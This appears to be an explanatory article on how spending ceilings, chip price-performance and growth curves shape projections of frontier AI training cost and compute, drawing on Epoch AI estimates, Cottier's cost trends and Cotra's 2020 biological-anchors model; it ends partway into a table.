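# Spending ceilings in projections of AI training cost and compute

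## How spending, chip prices and a ceiling determine training compute

Projections of AI training compute are estimates of how much computation developers will use to train their largest models in future years. Forecasters make them because AI systems have consistently performed better when trained with more computation. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, counted over the whole training run that produces a model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train its 2025 model Grok 4.

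Forecasters usually project training compute for a future year by multiplying the dollars a developer will spend on the largest run by the computation each dollar will buy. Spending on the largest run has been growing so much faster than the economy that this growth has to end at some point. A forecaster therefore needs a ceiling on this spending, in dollars or as a share of GDP, and a path by which spending reaches it.

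### Spending times price-performance

The basic identity is short:

training compute (FLOP) = spending (dollars) × price-performance (FLOP per dollar)

Training compute is the product of spending and chip performance per dollar, so their yearly growth factors multiply too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard with figures as of 5 November 2026, reports that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year and the performance of AI chips per dollar by a factor of 1.49. The product is 5.2, close to the dashboard's separate estimate that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020.

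Forecasters often work in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, so that they can add growth rates instead of multiplying them. Spending grows 3.5 times a year, or 0.54 OOM, and compute per dollar grows 1.49 times, or 0.17 OOM, so training compute grows by about 0.72 OOM a year. A spending ceiling matters so much in long projections because spending supplies three quarters of that growth. If spending on the largest run stopped growing and chips kept improving at the same pace, a tenfold increase in compute would take 5.8 years instead of 1.4.

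Epoch AI also names three physical sources of the growth in compute: more chips working in parallel, longer training, and better chips. The first two add chip-hours, which cost money, so they belong to the spending term. Better chips belong partly to spending and partly to price-performance, since new chips also tend to cost more. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did at its launch in 2016, adjusted for inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. The gain in price-performance is the ratio of the two, about 37 times.

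The 1.49 is less precise than its two decimals make it look. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to twelve quarters of chip sales, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, and the 90% interval runs from 1.36 to 1.66. Multiplying 3.5 by those bounds gives compute growth of 4.8 to 5.8 times a year, within Epoch AI's direct estimate of 4 to 6. Growth was uneven, with price-performance rising only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The estimate uses peak speeds from specification sheets and the purchase price of the chip without the rest of the server. It is in constant 2025 dollars, and the nominal figure is 1.45. The close match between 5.2 and 5 is partly luck, because the two estimates cover different years and different costs.

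To turn a particular sum of money into a particular number of FLOP takes a few more assumptions. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that, turned round, reads:

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. For Nvidia's H800, with a peak of 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation in the main phase of training and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% and $2, a dollar buys about 4.5×10¹⁷ FLOP, and a billion dollars buys 4.5×10²⁶. Across both ranges, a dollar buys between 1.8×10¹⁷ and 8.3×10¹⁷ FLOP. Dividing Grok 4's estimated FLOP by Epoch AI's cost estimate of $490 million gives a higher figure, about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Part of the gap may be due to hardware, because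 the H800 has slower memory and connections than the H100 chips in xAI's cluster, which is why Denain and Wu set its utilisation low. A difference of a factor of two or more in the starting level is therefore normal, and it doesn't affect the growth rate provided utilisation stays roughly steady.

### Why spending cannot outgrow the economy for ever

Suppose the largest training run of 2025 cost $0.5 billion, about what Grok 4 cost, and that this cost keeps multiplying by 3.5 each year. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, about 200,000 times the cost of that run. Even if the economy grows by 5% a year, after about ten years a single training run would cost as much as the world produces in a year. Nobody expects that, so either spending growth slows well before the mid-2030s or the economy starts to grow much faster than it ever has.

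The industry as a whole is closer to the limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total capital expenditure on AI, mostly for chips and data centres, at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026. That is almost 1% of world output and about 3% of US GDP. A leading developer can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a bigger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If two companies start at 20% and their compute grows a third faster than the total each year, they double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% in five, which leaves little room to keep outgrowing the industry.

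Epoch AI argues that after that point, keeping compute growth at 4 times a year would require the industry to more than double its capital expenditure every year, even with better chips. Even doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would take spending past $100 trillion in 2034. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy. A fixed dollar ceiling excludes this real possibility by assumption.

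### Four curves

Spending growth can end abruptly or gradually. In the table, S₀ is present spending, S is spending after t years and K is the ceiling. The growth rates are continuous, so growth by a factor of 3.5 a year corresponds to r = ln 3.5, or about 1.25.

| Curve | Spending after t years | Growth rate when spending is S |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | S₀·e^(rt) | r, always |
| Hard cap | the smaller of S₀·e^(rt) and K | r below K, then 0 |
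| Logistic | K ÷ [1 + (K/S₀ − 1)·e^(−rt)] | r·(1 − S/K) |
| Gompertz | K·exp[−ln(K/S₀)·e^(−αt)] | α·ln(K/S) |

In the exponential model, spending grows without a ceiling. With a hard cap, spending grows at the same rate until it reaches K, then stays there. Hardly anyone thinks a real industry would behave this way, but the curve is easy to compute and its assumptions are easy to see.

The logistic and Gompertz curves are both S-shaped and much older than AI. The actuary Benjamin Gompertz proposed his in 1825 to describe how death rates rise with age. Tjørve and Tjørve (2017), in *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach*, report that it has been used as a growth model even longer than the logistic. Biologists now fit both curves to growing populations and tumours, and *Understanding patient-derived tumor organoid growth* gives both equations.

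Logistic and Gompertz curves differ in how growth slows as spending approaches the ceiling. In a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling that spending has reached, so at 1% of the ceiling growth is only 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling. In a Gompertz curve, the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of K/S, where K is the ceiling and S is current spending, so each tenfold rise in spending lowers the growth rate by the same amount. The next table shows the growth rate under each curve, as a percentage of its starting value, for spending that starts at a thousandth of the ceiling.

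| Spending as a share of the ceiling | Hard cap | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (start) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 100% | 99% | 67% |
| 10% | 100% | 90% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 100% | 10% | 2% |

If the starting rate is 3.5 times a year, the constant α is 0.18, and the logarithmic gap to the ceiling shrinks by about 17% every year. Spending then multiplies by 3.1 in the first year, 2.6 in the second and 2.2 in the third. On a logistic curve with the same start and ceiling, spending would still multiply by almost 3.5 in the third year.

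The difference between the logistic and Gompertz curves is easy to miss on a chart with a linear dollar scale. *Hyperbolastic growth models* notes that each curve is steepest at a fixed fraction of its ceiling. The fractions are fairly close, at 50% for the logistic and about 37% for the Gompertz. On a logarithmic chart, which people who study compute nearly always use, the logistic is close to a straight line until spending is within about a factor of ten of the ceiling, while the Gompertz is curved throughout.

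Forecasters can therefore learn very little from past data about where a hard cap or a logistic ceiling lies. While spending is at 1% of the ceiling or less, both curves are practically the same as an exponential, and the difference is smaller than the noise in the cost estimates. They have to base K on something else, such as the size of the economy or the finances of the developers. A Gompertz curve differs in principle because it implies a slowdown that should already be visible. Whether past costs show one depends on how people estimate those costs.

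### Time to a hard cap

Under a hard cap, spending reaches the ceiling when S₀·e^(rt) = K. Taking logarithms gives the time:

t = ln(K/S₀) ÷ r

If spending starts at $0.5 billion in mid-2025 and grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, it reaches a ceiling of $100 billion in the autumn of 2029. K/S₀ is 200, and dividing its natural logarithm, 5.3, by r, which is 1.25, gives 4.2 years. If the ceiling is a share of GDP, it rises as the economy grows, and the divisor becomes r minus the economy's growth rate. Economic growth of 5% a year delays the date by about two months.

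The date when fast growth ends depends on the logarithm of the ceiling, so even a large change in the ceiling moves it little. Raising K tenfold, to $1 trillion, postpones it by only 1.8 years. People who disagree by a factor of ten about what the world will pay for a training run therefore disagree little about when spending stops growing, but their projections of later compute differ a lot. Once spending reaches the higher ceiling, compute is ten times higher in every later year than under the lower one, and better chips alone would take 5.8 years to make up that difference.

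The growth rate has more effect on when spending reaches the ceiling. At 2.4 times a year, an older estimate of growth in training costs, spending reaches $100 billion in 6 years instead of 4.2.

### Four kinds of spending

"Spending" in the formulas above is the cost of one training run. People quote at least four different sums for the cost of AI, and the largest is thousands of times the smallest.

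Start with the run itself. Its chips will still be useful when it ends, so it would be odd to charge it their full price. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, charge it only for the value that the hardware loses during the run, which is the amortised cost. They assume that hardware loses 0.14 OOM of value a year as better chips appear, so that it keeps 72% of its price after one year, and they calculate:

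amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.14 × ln 10

A year has 8,760 hours and the last two factors multiply to 0.32, so a 90-day run uses up about 8% of its cluster's value. With electricity added, Cottier and colleagues estimate a cost of $40 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average. Neither method includes staff pay and equity, which made up 29–49% of the total development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail.

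The acquisition cost is the price of the whole cluster. For GPT-4 it was about $800 million, twenty times the amortised figure. It is the better number for judging who can afford to compete and how much they stand to lose. Acquisition costs have since risen sharply, and a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre needs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A limit on cluster size constrains training runs less than one might think, because a developer can train for longer on the chips it already has. This raises the amortised cost and the compute but not the acquisition cost.

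A developer's total compute budget covers all its chip use in a year, including experiments, failed runs and inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and another $1.8 billion on inference, nearly all of it rent to cloud companies. Only around $0.5 billion went to the final training runs of the models it released. Denain and Wu similarly found that final runs took 12% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. Cottier and colleagues had earlier assumed, on evidence mostly from models of 2020 to 2022, that developing a model takes only 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. In the newer data, research and development compute spending is 4 to 10 times the spending on final runs. The two sets of ratios aren't strictly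 comparable, since the newer ones measure dollars and cover whole companies, including research that never led to a release. But they suggest that treating a compute budget as the cost of a training run overstates that cost by a large factor.

These budgets are growing quickly too. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI. Even if such a budget were capped, the company could still do bigger training runs by cutting back on experiments or on serving users.

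Capital expenditure across the industry is the largest of the four sums, at close to $1 trillion a year. The chips it pays for last several years, are shared by many companies, and serve advertising systems and ordinary cloud customers as well as frontier models. If this spending goes flat, the total stock of chips can keep growing for years, because each year's purchases add to the earlier chips that still work. The compute of the largest run, by contrast, grows only as fast as price-performance once spending on a single run goes flat.

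A $1 trillion ceiling on the industry's yearly capital expenditure would bind almost at once, whereas the amortised cost of one training run could grow 3.5 times a year from Grok 4's level until about 2031 before reaching the same figure. The industry ceiling implies a much lower limit on the cost of a run. If a tenth of one year's $1 trillion goes to a single developer, roughly in line with OpenAI's 10–15% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and the developer uses all of this hardware to train one model for 90 days, the run uses up about 8% of the $100 billion. Its amortised cost is therefore $8 billion, 125 times less than the industry ceiling. If the developer instead received 40% of the year's spending and trained the model for 180 days, the cost would be about $64 billion.

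## Fitting an exponential to past training costs

One way to project spending is to estimate what past training runs cost and extend the trend. Ben Cottier did this for 124 notable systems from 2009 to 2022 in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). The cost of a run grew by a factor of 3.1 a year (0.49 orders of magnitude) across all the systems, and by a factor of 1.6 (0.2 orders of magnitude) among the 25 that Cottier classed as large-scale. At the first rate, a single run would cost $233 billion in 2032. At the second, it would reach that cost in 2047, so the choice of sample moves the date by 15 years.

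### From FLOP to dollars

Developers rarely say what a training run cost, or how many chips they used and for how long. More often they publish enough detail for outsiders to estimate the total FLOP. Cottier therefore worked back from compute to cost:

cost = training compute ÷ (price-performance × utilisation × hardware life)

Price-performance here means peak FLOP per second per dollar of purchase price. Cottier assumed that every system ran at 35% utilisation and that developers used each chip continuously for two years before replacing it. In 2017 a dollar's worth of hardware had a peak speed of about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, so over two years at 35% utilisation it performed 2.2×10¹⁷ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind published in 2017, cost $1.5 million to train at roughly that rate. The formula omits staff, failed runs, networking equipment and electricity. Cottier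 put electricity at about a fifth of the hardware cost, based on OpenAI's GPT-3.

The 35% and the two years are guesses. A constant error in either would change the level of the costs but not their growth rate. However, if developers learned to use their chips better between 2009 and 2022, assuming a constant 35% understates the early costs and overstates their growth.

Cottier tried two sources for the price of hardware. The first was the average trend for 470 GPUs, the type of chip on which most AI systems train. Their price-performance doubled about every 2.5 years. Cottier could apply this trend to all 124 systems, and it gave growth of 0.51 OOM a year. The second source was the price of the Nvidia GPU that each developer had used, which Cottier could establish for 48 systems. This gave costs about twice as high and growth of 0.44 OOM a year. The slower growth came from the smaller set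 of systems, since the average price trend also gave 0.44 when Cottier applied it to the same 48. The headline figure of 0.49 is a weighted mixture of the two results.

Each of these rates comes from a log-linear regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of cost against publication date. Cottier estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which means drawing a new random sample from the existing data and refitting the line, in this case 1,000 times. The estimate is the average slope, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the slopes. Because the compute figures are estimates, Cottier also multiplied each system's compute by a random factor between 0.5 and 2 in every draw. This moved the ends of the interval by at most 0.01, because independent errors in that many systems mostly cancel.

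A bootstrap estimates how much the slope varies with which systems happen to be in the sample. It can't detect bias in the slope caused by the rule for choosing the systems, and that bias seems to be a large part of what went wrong with the large-scale group.

### Why the largest systems seemed to grow slowest

The table gives the growth rates for different subsets, all with the average GPU price trend.

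| Systems | Number | Growth (OOM a year) | 90% interval | Growth factor a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2009–2022 | 124 | 0.51 | 0.45–0.57 | 3.2 |
| 2009 to August 2015 | 23 | 0.55 | 0.34–0.75 | 3.5 |
| September 2015 to 2022 | 101 | 0.44 | 0.27–0.61 | 2.8 |
| 20 October 2017 to 2022 | 83 | 0.58 | 0.35–0.80 | 3.8 |
| Large-scale, 2015–2022 | 25 | 0.2 | 0.1–0.4 | 1.6 |

"Large-scale" systems were those that used far more compute than was normal for their date. Cottier started with an existing list and added five recent systems after looking at a chart. AlphaGo Zero, one of the extreme early cases, cost $1.5 million. That is 3.7 OOM above the trend line for all systems, or about 5,000 times the cost of a typical notable system of 2017. Two language models, Megatron-Turing NLG at $2.1 million and Google's PaLM at $3.2 million, beat that record about four years later, but PaLM was only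 1.7 OOM above the line, or 50 times the typical cost for its date.

The record training cost only slightly more than doubled between AlphaGo Zero and Minerva, the most expensive system in the data at $3.27 million in June 2022. That is 0.07 OOM a year. Over the same period, the cost of an average system rose about 250-fold on the fitted line. The fast rate therefore reflects ordinary systems catching up with the frontier, while the slow rate comes from measuring the frontier from an unusually expensive starting point. Moving the start of the sample from September 2015 to late October 2017, which removes the AlphaGo systems and some others, raises the growth rate for all systems from 0.44 to 0.58 OOM a year.

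The two trend lines can't both continue, because in 2030 an average notable system would cost $500 million and a large-scale one $80 million. Cottier pointed out that the gap in growth rates couldn't last, but still concluded that spending on the largest runs was growing significantly more slowly than spending on notable systems overall.

Later work casts doubt on that conclusion. In their 2024 paper, Cottier and colleagues compared several rules for selecting frontier models. The rule that selected models by their distance above the general compute trend left out many earlier models and gave a flatter cost trend than the other rules. The large-scale group was selected in a similar way.

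### When a run would cost $233 billion

To estimate when spending growth would end, Cottier assumed a ceiling of 1% of US GDP in 2021, or $233 billion, following a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. As with any hard cap, the time until spending reaches the ceiling is the distance to it in orders of magnitude (OOM) divided by the growth rate in OOM per year.

The projection starts from Minerva in mid-2022. The ceiling is about 71,000 times Minerva's cost, or 4.85 orders of magnitude (OOM) higher. If spending grows by 0.49 OOM a year, it reaches the ceiling after 9.9 years, in 2032 (90% interval 2031 to 2036). At 0.2 OOM a year, it takes 24 years, until 2047 (interval 2035 to 2071). The 0.2 figure is rounded from a large-scale slope of 0.25, which would give 2042, about five years earlier.

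Cottier believed neither date and offered an adjusted guess of 2040, with an interval of 2033 to 2062. This guess starts from a cost of $380 million at the beginning of 2025 and uses a growth rate of 0.2 OOM a year. The large-scale slope is also 0.2, but Cottier reached this rate separately, first combining the fast and slow rates to get 0.39. At that rate, spending would reach the $200 billion ceiling around 2035, which Cottier thought possible but less than 50% likely. Cotra's expectation that growth would slow after 2025 also supported a lower rate. Cottier therefore halved the 0.39, and said that the size of the cut was a matter of intuition.

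This is a reasonable way to form an opinion, but it makes the 2040 date much less empirical than it looks. Cottier used the ceiling to help choose the growth rate, then used that rate to estimate when spending would reach the ceiling. Someone who found a $200 billion run in 2035 easy to imagine could have kept the growth rate of 0.39 on the same data.

### How far the starting cost matters

If the true starting cost is ten times the estimate, the projected cost reaches the spending ceiling earlier by one OOM divided by the growth rate, which is about two years at 0.49 OOM a year and five years at 0.2. The next table gives the year it reaches the ceiling for three possible costs of the most expensive training run at the start of 2025: $60 million (Minerva's cost extended at the fast rate), $380 million (Cottier's adjusted figure), and $1.5 billion (the top of Cottier's 90% interval).

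| Cost at the start of 2025 | 0.2 OOM a year | 0.3 OOM a year | 0.49 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | 2043 | 2037 | 2032 |
| $380 million | 2039 | 2034 | 2031 |
| $1.5 billion | 2036 | 2032 | 2029 |

The middle row shows 2039 rather than Cottier's 2040 because Cottier ran a simulation over the whole range of inputs. Changing the starting cost moves the date by seven years if growth is slow and by three if it is fast.

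The starting cost was uncertain. Three outside estimates for PaLM ranged from $9.2 million to $23.1 million, against Cottier's $3.2 million, and one for AlphaGo Zero was $35 million, against Cottier's $1.5 million. The outside estimates used cloud rental prices, which include the cloud company's profit. Google was then offering 55% off its list price for a three-year commitment, so the true cost to a large developer was probably less than half of these estimates. Cottier also considered errors in the second method, which used actual GPU prices. Bulk discounts and falling chip prices suggested that true costs were about half the estimates, while cloud margins, electricity and networking suggested they were double, so these errors nearly cancel. Cottier still settled on twice the calculated cost, to give the outside estimates some weight, with a 90% interval from 0.4 to 10 times.

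The bigger problem was that the data included only published systems. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, five months before Cottier's estimates for Epoch AI came out, but didn't release it until March 2023. The 2024 paper estimates that GPT-4 cost $40 million, twelve times as much as Minerva. Part of that difference comes from a more complete costing method. But GPT-4 used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost at least $11 million by Cottier's 2023 formula. The most expensive run to date had therefore already cost over three times the assumed starting point.

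A starting cost can also be too high. In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology extended an older trend in compute and estimated that a training run at the end of 2021 would cost $450 million. Cottier was 70% confident that every run that year had cost less than $45 million. Lohn and Musser had costs growing by 1 OOM a year, so a tenfold error in the starting cost shifts their projection by only one year. The growth rate mattered more. It brought the cost of one training run to the whole of US GDP by about 2027, which they meant as proof that the trend would break.

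### Frontier models from 2015 to 2023

The 2024 paper has better inputs and a better rule for choosing models. Cottier and colleagues calculated costs in three ways. The first is the amortised cost, meaning the hardware value that a run uses up, plus electricity. The second multiplies chip-hours by historical cloud rental prices, by default the price for a three-year commitment. The third adds the cost of staff and of compute for experiments, but it took much more work, and they applied it to only four models. The growth rates come from the first two.

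The sample was drawn from 276 models from October 2015 to the end of 2023 and includes those that ranked in the top ten by training compute at release. Ranking improves on the 2023 approach because it depends little on how many small models are in the database and doesn't require a model to be a fixed distance above a trend line. Using the top 3, 5 or 20 instead gave similar growth.

The amortised cost of training grew by a factor of 2.4 a year across 41 models, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. This is 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, between the two rates from 2023. Estimates based on rental prices grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarised a first version of the same work, which covered 45 models and also found growth of 2.4 times a year.

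The weakest input is the price of Google's own AI chips (TPUs). Google doesn't sell them, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what each generation would cost to make and what an equivalent GPU would cost to buy. The GPU price was roughly four to five times the manufacturing cost, and they used a value in between, about $5,000 per chip. When they dropped the models that depend on this estimate, growth rose to 3.0 times a year and the remaining 22 models lay much closer to the line. The treatment of Google's chips affects the result more than the choice between purchase and rental prices. Changing the assumed depreciation rate within its plausible range did not significantly change growth.

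The level of training costs is less certain than their growth. Cottier and colleagues could compare their estimates with real spending for two models. Meta's OPT-175B cost $1.98 million according to its training log, against an amortised estimate of $0.7 million and a rental estimate of $1.5 million. BLOOM, a model from a publicly funded research project, probably cost about $1.2 million, which is between its amortised and rental estimates. The amortised method underestimated the cost in both cases, though two models are a small sample.

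The prediction of a billion-dollar run starts from GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023. At 2.4 times a year, cost grows 28-fold by the beginning of 2027, to $1.1 billion. The ends of the 90% interval give $0.6 billion and $2.3 billion. If GPT-4 actually cost $80 million, as the usual gap between the two methods would suggest, cost reaches $1 billion about a year earlier. Cottier and colleagues also quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who in April 2024 expected developers to spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year.

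### The cost of the machines

Another check on spending is the cost of clusters instead of training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collects data on about 500 large AI clusters. It fits a trend to the 57 that began operating between January 2019 and March 2025 and ranked in the world's top ten by performance at the time. The purchase cost of their hardware grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 2.1. The leading cluster in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, cost about $7 billion. If the trend continued, the leading cluster in June 2030 would cost $200 billion.

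That sum is close to Cottier's $233 billion, but it is an acquisition cost. The amortised cost of a 90-day run on such a cluster would be about $16 billion.

Pilz and colleagues offer two reasons why their 1.9 is lower than the 2.4 for training runs. The first is that the largest runs have been getting longer, by 1.4 times a year, so each run uses up a larger part of its cluster's value. Multiplying 1.9 by 1.4 gives 2.7, more than enough to explain the difference. The second is the rising cost of research staff, which can't explain it because the 2.4 doesn't include staff.

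Longer training runs don't fully explain the difference either. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of acquiring the clusters behind their frontier models, which doesn't depend on run length. They found growth of 2.5 times a year, with an interval of 2.1 to 3.0, still well above 1.9. Differences between the samples probably explain much of the remaining gap. The list of supercomputers includes government machines for general science, such as Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which led in 2019 and cost about $200 million. Expensive early machines flatten a trend line, as AlphaGo Zero did. For company-owned clusters alone, Pilz and colleagues found growth of 2.06 times a year. The periods also differ, and the Pilz data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity.

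For several years, the cost of training runs could grow faster than the cost of the machines because developers had spare computing capacity. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company clusters had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed.

### How the estimates have held up

For the beginning of 2025, the simple extension from Minerva gave $60 million and Cottier's adjusted guess was $380 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of those ranges imply a cost of about $400 million. The adjusted guess was very close to this figure, while the simple extension was too low by a factor of six or seven. Amodei's billion was more than twice the figure, though he may have meant a broader measure of cost.

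Grok 4 followed in mid-2025 at $490 million, which Epoch AI calculated both from rental prices and from depreciation plus electricity. Extending Minerva's cost to the same date gives $96 million at the fast rate and $13 million at the slow one. Different costing methods account for some of that shortfall, but the slow trend now looks like a poor guide to frontier training costs.

The 2024 trend predicted costs more accurately. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, growth of 2.4 times a year gives about $310 million in mid-2025. Grok 4 cost 1.6 times that, a difference well within the error of a single estimate. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the cost grew by a factor of 2.9 a year, or 2.2 if GPT-4 cost $80 million.

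It is harder to say whether anyone has yet spent a billion dollars on one training run. If costs had grown 2.4 times a year from Grok 4's, they would have reached a billion dollars in the spring of 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database, and in July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. But the record can rise only when a developer discloses enough for someone to estimate a cost, so a flat stretch may reflect secrecy rather than limited spending. Affordability is hardly the obstacle, since a billion dollars is about a tenth of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, by Epoch AI's figures.

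Estimates of the growth rate have risen. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* still gave 2.4 times a year in September 2025, but Epoch AI's dashboard gave 3.5 in November 2026. The newer figure is above the 90% interval in the 2024 paper and close to the 3.1 that Cottier found for all systems in 2023. An extrapolation from the cost of Grok 4 reaches $233 billion for a training run in 2032 at 2.4 times a year, or in 2030 at 3.5. The simple extrapolation of 2023 also gave 2032, because its faster growth offset a starting cost that was too low.

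## Cotra's 2020 model and the ceiling of 1% of GDP

Cottier took the 1% ceiling from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra estimated when an AI project could first afford the compute to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knows how much compute that takes, so Cotra estimated it from the human brain and other biological quantities in six ways, the "biological anchors". The median estimates run from 10²⁸ FLOP, based on the processing a brain does between birth and age 32, to 10⁴¹ FLOP, based on all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Cotra then projected how much compute the largest project could buy in each year to 2100, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount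 needed. According to a summary by Epoch AI, the model gave a probability of about 8% that the compute would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

### The spending inputs

Cotra's spreadsheet multiplies spending by FLOP per dollar, with these inputs:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of the most expensive run at the start of 2025 | $1 billion (in 2020 dollars) |
| Doubling time of that cost at the start | 2 years |
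| Ceiling on that cost | 1% of the GDP of the largest economy |
| Growth of that GDP | 3% a year |
| FLOP per dollar at the start of 2025 | 4×10¹⁷ |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years |
| Maximum FLOP per dollar | 10²⁴ |

Cotra calculated the two-year doubling time from her guesses of what a training run would cost in 2025 and in 2040, rather than fitting it to past costs. Hadshar quotes this reasoning page by page in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's inputs with those from a 2022 forecasting tournament.

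Cotra guessed that spending on a single training run would reach $1 billion in 2025. The most expensive published run when she wrote was AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, at roughly $1 million. Reaching $1 billion in five years would take ten doublings, one every six months, which she thought was in line with the recent pace. She expected several companies to be excited enough about deep learning to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run even if it produced little more than promising research results.

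To estimate spending in 2040, Cotra asked how much a company could raise if it believed it could train a transformative model. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. Large technology companies tended to be worth about ten times their cash, and Cotra thought one might borrow 10–50% of its market value for such a project, or another $100–500 billion. She also expected these companies to grow as a share of the economy, so she considered a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars possible by 2040. Because a whole project costs perhaps 2 to 10 times as much as its final training run, she estimated that the run itself would cost $100 billion.

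Spending that grows from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years doubles every 2.3 years, which Cotra called "about two years". Her spreadsheet template uses a doubling time of 2 years, but Hadshar gives her input as 2.5 years. The dates below are sensitive to this small difference.

### A smooth approach to the ceiling

Spending in Cotra's model approaches the ceiling smoothly. The spreadsheet specifies the two-year doubling time only for the start of the period, and Hadshar describes the doubling time as lengthening until spending grows at the same rate as GDP. Lennart Heim writes in *Transformative AI and Compute* that Cotra models spending, compute prices and algorithmic progress as logistic curves. Cottier simplified this to a hard cap.

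To work the path by hand, take US GDP in 2025 as $24 trillion in 2020 dollars, so that the ceiling starts at $240 billion. A hard cap is the easier case. Spending grows at a continuous rate of r = 0.347 a year (doubling every two years) and the ceiling at g = 0.030 (3% a year), so spending catches up after

t = ln(240) ÷ (0.347 − 0.030) = 17.3 years

That is 2042, when the ceiling has risen to $400 billion. With a doubling time of 2.5 years, it would be 2047.

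For the smooth version, let spending as a share of the ceiling follow a logistic curve:

spending = K₀·e^(gt) ÷ [1 + (K₀/S₀ − 1)·e^(−(r − g)t)]

Here K₀ is $240 billion and S₀ is $1 billion. Spending growth starts at r and falls to g, as Cotra intended. This is a reconstruction from the inputs, so the spreadsheet's values may differ somewhat.

| Start of year | Spending, hard cap | Spending, logistic | FLOP per dollar | Compute, logistic (FLOP) |
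|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | $1 billion | 4×10¹⁷ | 4×10²⁶ |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | $5.6 billion | 1.6×10¹⁸ | 9×10²⁷ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | $29 billion | 6.4×10¹⁸ | 2×10²⁹ |
| 2040 | $180 billion | $120 billion | 2.6×10¹⁹ | 3×10³⁰ |
| 2045 | $430 billion | $300 billion | 1.0×10²⁰ | 3×10³¹ |
| 2050 | $500 billion | $460 billion | 4.1×10²⁰ | 2×10³² |

The logistic path passes $120 billion in 2040, fairly close to the $100 billion that Cotra had in mind. Doubling every two years without slowing would give $180 billion. Otherwise, the choice of curve makes little difference. The two paths are furthest apart in 2042, when the hard cap allows twice as much spending as the logistic path, and a factor of two is small compared with the thirteen orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest anchors.

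Before spending nears the ceiling, compute grows by a factor of 1.87 a year, the product of 1.41 from spending and 1.32 from cheaper compute. Once spending grows only as fast as GDP, compute grows by a factor of 1.36 a year, so a tenfold increase takes 7.5 years instead of 3.7. Cotra also limited price-performance to 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. If price-performance doubled every 2.5 years, it would reach that limit in 2078, and after that compute would grow only as fast as GDP.

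### What a ceiling of 0.1% or 5% would change

The next table uses hard caps because their dates are easy to check. Its last column gives the year in which the largest project could afford 10³² FLOP. Before any allowance for better algorithms, that is roughly the median requirement under one of Cotra's anchors, which assumes a brain-sized neural network that learns from quick feedback.

| Ceiling | Spending reaches it in | Cost of a run then | Compute in 2050 (FLOP) | 10³² FLOP affordable in |
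|---|---|---|---|---|
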